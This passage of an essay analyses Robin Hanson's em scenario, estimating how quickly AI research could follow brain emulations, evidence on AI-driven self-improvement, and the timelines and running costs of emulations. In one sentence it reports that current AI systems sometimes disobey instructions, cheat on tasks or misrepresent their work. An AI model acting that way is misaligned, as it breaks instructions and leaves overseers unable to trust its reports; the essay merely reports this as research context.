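The full hundred-billion-fold increase would make progress about 316,000 times faster, reducing the 150 years to a little over four hours. Even with Hanson's diminishing returns, AI would follow within hours if someone could pay for that many ems. His case for a long era therefore depends on the first reply, about cost, and on how soon a much larger research effort becomes affordable.

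To see how much this matters, suppose AI research starts the em era with M times its previous researchers, and that their number then grows in step with the economy. If the economy doubles every d years, W years of work take

T = 2d × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / (2d × √M))

The table uses W = 150 and a previous workforce of a thousand researchers.

| Increase in researchers at the start | Human-speed ems | Hardware at $30,000 each | Time to AI if the economy doubles monthly | If it doubles yearly |
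|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $30 million | 19 months | 11.5 years |
| 100 times | 100,000 | $3 billion | 12 months | 5.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 1 million | $30 billion | 8.7 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 million times | 1 billion | $30 trillion | 43 days | 53 days |

Hanson's estimate of ten months corresponds to a starting increase of about 400 times. That is affordable if ems are cheap from the beginning, so his estimate is reasonable if the economy doubles every month. If the economy doubles only once a year, the same ems finish the work in fewer doublings, because they can think faster but factories can't speed up as much. With a thousandfold starting increase, AI arrives after fewer than three doublings instead of nearly nine.

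The table's starting point of a thousand researchers is also too low now. Chan and colleagues say the leading AI companies employ thousands, so a million ems would be a smaller increase than the table shows.

Hanson applies diminishing returns to researchers' speed as well as their number, which is harder to justify. Two researchers may unknowingly do the same experiment, but a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate her own work. If a whole laboratory ran twice as fast, equipment included, it would produce the same results in half the time. For the hardware cost of a billion ems at human speed, the original thousand researchers could run a million times faster. They could then finish 150 years of work in about 80 minutes if their experiments also ran a million times faster, which they wouldn't.

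### What studies of research spending show

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander thought Hanson had very little evidence that extra research spending brings less than proportionate progress. Hanson had cited a study relating government spending on agricultural research to crop productivity. Alexander objected that the study was weak evidence about AI, and that private research spending usually has a much larger effect than public spending. He was right about the study, and Hanson didn't address the point in his response on Overcoming Bias.

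McCluskey found that Hanson cited a second source elsewhere in the book, a 2004 paper by Ulku on total research spending in 30 countries. Ulku found that a larger stock of research is associated with more innovation, which is associated with higher income per person, but found no evidence of constant returns. McCluskey compared this with the OECD study Alexander used, which covers 16 countries, and couldn't tell whether the two disagreed. He thought the OECD study was probably consistent with Hanson's claim too.

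These studies can't settle the argument, because 150 years of work could still take 55 days even if returns clearly diminish. They also compare countries whose spending differs by far less than a factor of a thousand.

The evidence on fishing out is better. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms, so that steady progress took more and more researchers. If AI is similar, the final 150 years of work will be harder than the first 150.

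Suppose the number of AI researchers has to double every twenty years to keep progress steady. Under the square-root rule, the speed of a fixed-size team would then halve with every forty years' worth of progress. With a millionfold increase in researchers, the work would take about 260 days instead of 55. If the increase were a thousandfold at first, the work would take about 13 months if the economy doubled monthly and 6.3 years if it doubled yearly.

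Fishing out therefore lengthens the era, but it could still be short. *From Grind to Grasp* also notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if researchers can do more work in a given time and share what they learn. Ems would be unusually good at both.

### When progress produces more researchers

So far the number of researchers has depended only on money. But when the researchers are software, better software can produce more of them from the same computers. Ord represents this by setting L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing and A is how efficiently the software uses it. The formula becomes

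dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the exponent on A is greater than 1, growth keeps getting faster even with no new computers. This happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when

r = λ / β > 1

The return to research, r, is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Hanson's square-root rule doesn't rule out such an acceleration, because β could be less than one half.

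For ems, the software that matters first is the emulation program. Shulman's 2008 post describes a project that has just made ems cheap enough to do its own engineering. Running another copy of one of its engineers is now cheaper than hiring someone, so computing hardware becomes the main limit. If s is the accumulated knowledge in researcher-years, h is the hardware and e is the number of ems that each unit of hardware can run, then

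ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman argues that a government could give the project much of the nation's computing power, enough to run many millions of ems, and that this would lead to extremely rapid improvement.

His equation supports a weaker conclusion. Ten times as much hardware makes every stage happen ten times faster, but whether the process accelerates or slows down depends on how e changes with s. Hanson expected the easy gains to run out quickly, and engineers can probably simplify an emulation only so far without damaging the mind it runs. But a process that eventually slowed down could still produce large gains first, and with enough hardware it could produce them within weeks.

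The software of ordinary AI may have more room to improve. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high, AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, which is still far longer than a few hours.

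### Evidence from AI systems that do AI research

By 2026 AI companies were already testing part of the objection by using AI systems to develop their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this process can sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

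r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here x is the proportional increase in research effort when the index rises by one point, and 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly ability responds to more efficient software. They take r to be about 1, because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A one-point improvement would then have to raise research productivity by at least

1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

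To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They found no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at the start of that period. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9% per point

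which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

The result depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at any of these values of r. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

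Anthropic's September 2026 figures show how quickly AI companies are handing research over to AI. Claude "leads" a piece of work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

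That is probably several times the number of human researchers at Anthropic, yet Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady. Adding tens of thousands of AI workers has not made progress tens of times faster. This isn't good evidence for diminishing returns, because the agents are less capable than the researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

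### How well AI workers represent ems

An em of a good researcher could do that person's whole job from the first day, without the gaps in ability that hold back today's AI systems. If poor judgement about which experiments to run limits today's AI agents, a million ems with good judgement would help much more than 30,000 agents have.

But ems would benefit less from their own progress than AIs doing the same research. AIs that improve AI also improve the next generation of researchers, while ems that improve ordinary AI get better tools but keep the same minds, unless they also improve the emulation program. The feedback would be weak until ordinary AI was good enough to do much of the research itself. After that, the remaining progress to human level could be quick.

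Ems would probably also need far more computing than equally capable AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If an em needs ten thousand times as much computing as an equally capable AI, the same computers would run only hundreds of ems. Hardware will be much cheaper by the time ems arrive, but estimates of the AI workforce that today's computers could support don't apply to ems.

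### Computers for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a developer adds a million ems but no computers for experiments, the benefit depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

In the table below, researchers account for a third of research effort and experiments for the other two-thirds. The one-third figure comes from an estimate of the share of model training costs spent on researchers' salaries. Each row assumes a millionfold increase in researchers, no extra computing for experiments, and Hanson's square-root rule.

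| How well thought replaces experiments | Increase in research effort | Time for 150 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments don't limit progress | 1 million times | 55 days |
| Moderately well (effort = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3)) | 100 times | 15 years |
| Poorly (an elasticity of substitution of one half) | 1.5 times | 122 years |

The last two times may be too long, because the square-root rule may already reflect shortages of equipment. Without the rule, they would be 1.5 years and 100 years.

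Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computers replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it isn't clear that they must. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better researchers might find ways to do this more often.

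Hanson's book also suggests that better hardware has made better algorithms possible. McCluskey gave this less than a 50% chance of being correct, because the only paper Hanson cited for it doesn't discuss the cause. More recent evidence favours Hanson. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and co-authors that much of the progress in AI algorithms has been far more useful for large models than small ones. If so, ems could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for enough computers to use them.

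If the need for experiments seriously limits AI research, developers would have to buy much more computing power as well as more ems. AI progress would then depend largely on the world's stock of chips, which would grow with the em economy. Hanson's assumption that AI advances roughly in step with the economy is more reasonable in this case than under the square-root rule, though an economy whose workers ran on computers might make chips faster than most other things.

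Training a model also takes time. Chan and colleagues say that a run can currently last three months or more, which an em at 1,000 times human speed would experience as at least 250 years. If AI needed five more generations of models, each trained for three months, it would take at least 15 months to arrive, however fast the researchers thought. Developers could shorten this by using more chips, training more efficiently or improving an existing model after its main training. Ord shows that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. AI could follow ems within hours only if the remaining training runs took minutes or the last step didn't need a long run.

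All the estimates of r come from a period when AI was improving quickly. If AI had stalled before ems arrived, despite thousands of researchers and enormous budgets, the return to AI research would probably be much lower than today. A million fast ems might still find a missing idea within weeks. But if AI had stalled for lack of computers, the ems would add little, and they would need many of the same chips themselves.

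## If ordinary AI comes first, how soon emulations would follow

If ordinary AI reaches human level first, as now seems much more likely, AI systems could finish the work on brain emulation. Emulations would probably arrive sooner than they would have without AI, but cheap AI workers would already be doing most of the jobs that Hanson expected emulations to do.

### What AI could take over

AI has already made it much cheaper to correct mistakes in traced neurons. A millimetre of nerve fibre can pass through 50,000 images, so even a low error rate leaves many neurons broken into pieces or wrongly joined to others.

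Google's PATHFINDER assembles pieces of neurons in many ways. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron in its branching, curvature and proportions. PATHFINDER reduced human checking roughly 80-fold on high-quality images of one type, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to confirm this result on other types.

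Schons puts PATHFINDER's rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, checking a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take

500 × 10⁹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

At $10 an hour, roughly what outsourced proofreaders cost, that is $74 million. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so proofreading it would take 18 billion hours, or nine million people working full time for a year. An 80-fold gain therefore makes a mouse brain affordable, but a human brain needs software to do almost all the checking, which advanced AI could probably manage.

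AI could also choose the experiments, write the equations for each type of cell, and adjust them until the model matched recordings from living brains. It might make some laboratory work unnecessary. In one recent project, researchers trained a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from tissue structure alone. The network was accurate on samples outside its training data, so future projects may not have to stain for every protein.

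### What AI would still have to wait for

Learning the rules by which synapses change will probably require experiments on living cells. Researchers can grow neurons, stimulate them, and then kill and preserve them to see what changed. Each neuron gives only one measurement, and a batch takes one to three months to mature. By one 2026 estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules.

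Detailed computer simulations of synapses could replace some of these experiments. They currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, although each one provides more information. A very capable AI could make the simulations cheaper but would have few ways to make neurons mature faster. It would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

Scanning is physical work too. Technicians or robots have to preserve the brain, cut it up, swell the pieces, stain them and put them under microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues say this takes four or five days for a thin section. A human brain would make about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and preparing them would take several weeks even with unlimited staff.

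Imaging depends on the number of microscopes. The best demonstration with ordinary light microscopes covered 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain needs

1,200,000 / 1.35 ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

Another design records about 56 times as many points per second, which would reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years. But it currently resolves details of about 250 by 750 nanometres, and tracing every neuron requires resolving details of roughly 20 by 50 nanometres. Nobody has yet built a microscope with both that speed and the resolution needed.

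### A schedule

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, sets out how long these steps would take after advanced AI arrives, assuming that AI has removed every obstacle that isn't physical. Its author used Claude extensively for the calculations and writing, and credits Claude with the appendices.

| Step | What has to happen | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules for neurons and synapses | Grow two batches of neurons if simulation replaces most experiments, or three to four if it doesn't | 3–12 |
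| Test on a mouse | Scan a mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's, probably more than once | 2–4 |
| Scan a human | Prepare, image and reconstruct the brain | 2–4 |

Each step mostly depends on the one before, so their times add up to 7 to 20 months. The author thinks it could easily take more than twelve months, and that the very best case is about six, which would require some steps to overlap.

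The memo's imaging figures agree with those of Zanichelli and colleagues, with one exception. Those researchers calculated that twenty electron microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. The memo's author writes as if the scan had already been done, which it has not.

The best case also assumes about $10 billion for equipment. To finish 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in three months, a project would need 64,000 microscopes. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $11–16 billion, or perhaps half that if the project assembled them itself from components. So $10 billion is about right for a single round of staining, which can label four to six proteins. Three rounds would triple the cost or the time.

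The world makes only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Factories would have to make tens of thousands in the months researchers spent growing neurons and testing mice. That may be realistic in an economy full of capable robots, but it would be very hard in the first months after human-level AI.

The timeline also leaves little room for failure. If an emulated mouse behaved wrongly because the rules were wrong, another batch of neurons and another test would take three to seven months. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of working, developers would need three attempts on average, and the total would rise to between 13 and 34 months.

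A mouse also can't show whether the rules are good enough for a human. According to the memo, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical changes affect how they learn and feel. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair the formation of memories. An em with slightly wrong learning rules might be like someone who has taken a drug for years, or it might be insane.

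Such faults might appear only after long runs, which would add to the schedule. If the fault were only in the rules, developers could correct them and run the same scan again. If the scan had missed an important protein, they would need to scan another brain, because scanning destroys the original.

### Whether AI would speed up everything

Schons expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in some parts of the work, but he doubts that they would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Processing tissue takes as long as the chemistry and physics require. The laboratory skills take years of practice, the equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical problems. Predicting what a neuron will do might also require hundreds of molecular labels, and applying two hundred, at five per round, would take forty rounds of staining.

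The effect of a few slow steps is easy to calculate. If a project would take T years without AI, a share q of it can't speed up, and the rest becomes m times faster, it takes

T × (q + (1 − q) / m)

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. If a fifth of that time can't be shortened, the project will take more than four years however good AI becomes. It could take only one year only if less than 5% of the time can't be shortened.

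But Schons was answering readers impressed by recent AI progress, not describing a world with human-level AI. AI that could do nearly all paid work could also do the work of skilled laboratory technicians, and it would make equipment cheaper, so two of his reasons would matter much less. The chemistry, the ethical problems and the risk of unwelcome discoveries would remain.

A very capable AI might instead find a better way to scan. The memo's author is sceptical, because a scanner has to record petabytes of detail spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in tiny volumes, and scanning a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years.

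This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will scan a living brain in enough detail, but a weaker reason to doubt that faster methods will be found for dead tissue. Imaging a human brain at the usual resolution produces about 10²¹ bytes, while the wiring and synapse strengths would fit in about 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, so microscopes record roughly half a million times as much data as an emulation needs. A method that recorded less might be much faster, though nobody has one yet.

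It seems reasonable to guess that ems would arrive one to three years after human-level AI if someone started a well-funded project at once. That would be quick by most standards, since ems would take decades without advanced AI. But the project might start late, because governments and companies would have many other uses for their best AI systems and few of them would urgently need an em.

### What an em would cost to run

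The memo's author estimates that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use. These rent for about $2 an hour each, so the middle estimate of 20,000 chips gives

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

The estimate depends on a large saving in computation. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take at least 400,000 chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so almost all of those updates change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives needs 10 to 50 times less computing overall.

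Memory then becomes the limit. By the author's figures, an em that can learn has to store 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that requires 37,500 to 62,500 chips, well above the middle estimate. To run an em on 20,000 chips, developers would have to discard many of its weakest synapses, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work properly without them. Schons's figure of 1 to 3 petabytes gives 12,500 to 37,500 chips, but that is for the simplest model neurons. An em that keeps all its synapses and can learn might therefore cost $80,000 an hour or more.

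The table uses the middle estimate and an em running at human speed. The last column applies the roadmap's two trends in the price of computing.

| Competitor | Cost per hour | How much cheaper an em must become | Years of cheaper chips needed (slower / faster trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 | 200 times | 15 / 9 |
| Worker on $30 an hour | $30 | 1,300 times | 20 / 12 |
| AI system using 100 chips | $200 | 200 times | Cheaper chips don't help |
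| AI system using 16 chips | $32 | 1,250 times | Cheaper chips don't help |

If the same chips could run the em at five times human speed, an hour of its work would cost $8,000, and the reductions needed would be a fifth as large.

Cheaper chips would eventually make ems cheaper than human workers, but they would make AI cheaper too:

cost of an em / cost of an AI worker = chips per em / chips per AI worker

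Cheaper chips would reduce hardware costs for emulations and AI by the same proportion, so they would not help emulations catch up. To catch up, emulations would need software that improved faster than AI's, or hardware that helped them more than it helped AI.

The gap may be larger than the table suggests, because AI systems often work faster than people. In the memo's example, an AI writes 2,000 words for a few cents, at $10 to $30 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). An em would take several hours and cost more than $100,000. The two texts might not be equally good, and a hard task could require the AI to make many attempts. But even if the AI used a thousand times as many tokens, its text would cost less than $100.

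### Why ems couldn't live on the leftover jobs

Economists often point out that people can keep earning wages even when someone else is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. Biological humans might keep some work in an AI economy for the same reason.

The argument doesn't help ems much because, unlike biological humans, they compete with AI for the computers they run on. If 20,000 chips can run one em or 1,250 AI workers, the em has to earn as much as all 1,250 AI workers, or the owner of the chips would make more money by running AI.

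There also wouldn't be enough chips for an em economy soon after AI arrived. One forecast used in the memo puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. All of those chips could run 5,000 ems, and 1% of them could run 50. Replacing the world's 3.5 billion workers with ems at human speed would take 700,000 times as many ems as all the chips could run. If ems ran at five times human speed and never stopped working, it would still take about 33,000 times as many.

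Meanwhile AI would probably keep getting better. It would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped just when AI was good enough to build ems. The memo also gives reasons to think the brain is far from the cheapest way to do intellectual work. Evolution had to build it from living cells, and much of it controls the body or does other things an accountant's employer doesn't need. A faithful em would inherit all of this, while AI developers can leave it out.

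### Cheaper ems

The case for ems improves if developers can compress them. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to match what the brain does, around a thousandth of what the detailed simulation needs. If the whole cost fell in proportion, an em would cost $40 an hour, close to an ordinary wage.

But memory would have to shrink as well. Even a compact record of every synapse takes about 2 petabytes, which would fill more than 26,000 of the chips. A cheap em would have to lose most of this detail without losing the person's skills. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but it might be, since much of the detail may have little effect on how someone works.

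Developers might train a smaller network to copy the em's behaviour. The memo's author thinks this could work fairly cheaply for the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over years. To learn those changes, the network might need examples from ems that had lived through those years. Running an em for ten subjective years at five times human speed and $40,000 an hour would take two years and cost about $700 million. The cost would matter less if employers then used millions of copies. Gathering these examples would also raise a moral problem, because someone might have to live through those years just to produce training data.

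Special hardware could also lower costs. Once the program skips idle synapses, an em needs far more memory than processing, so much of an expensive AI chip's processing power goes unused. By the memo's figures, the computation alone would need about 2,000 to 7,500 chips. Hardware with more memory for each processor could therefore be several times cheaper. No company would design it for a few dozen ems today, but it might be worth doing if AIs could do the engineering for almost nothing.

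Together these savings could bring the cost of ems below today's human wages within a few years of their arrival, but probably not below the price of AI, because developers could also compress AI systems and design better chips for them. An em economy in Hanson's sense would need AI to stop improving, or governments to restrict it, while ems kept getting cheaper.

### Work that needs a particular person

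Some customers might pay for an em of a particular person. A few performers and speakers already earn more than $40,000 an hour, and an em of one of them could appear in several places at once, or after the original had died. Families might want advice from a dead parent. Customers who cared whether the em really was that person would not accept a cheaper AI. This demand could support some ems, but such work is a small part of the economy, and the living person would be much cheaper for most of it.

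People might also want ems of officials or scientists they trust to supervise AI, since an em would start with human values. The memo's author doubts that an em would deserve more trust than a well-tested AI, especially in circumstances no human has faced. Biological humans with AI tools could also do much of the supervising for much less money. Ems would have an advantage mainly if supervisors had to think much faster than humans, which the first ems probably couldn't do.

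Brain emulations could exist even if they couldn't compete with AI for paid work. Schons wants them mainly as scientific tools, for example to try some mental health experiments before doing them on living brains. A laboratory could run an emulation for an hour at a time, and it would be useful for research even if an AI could write reports more cheaply.

Many people might also want to become ems to live longer. They would be customers rather than workers, and they could pay from savings or a share of the wealth that AI produced. At $40,000 an hour, a year at human speed would cost $350 million, so at first only the very rich could afford it. If the cost fell ten-thousandfold, a year would cost $35,000. Large numbers of ems might then live in an economy run by AI, with hardly any working for a living.
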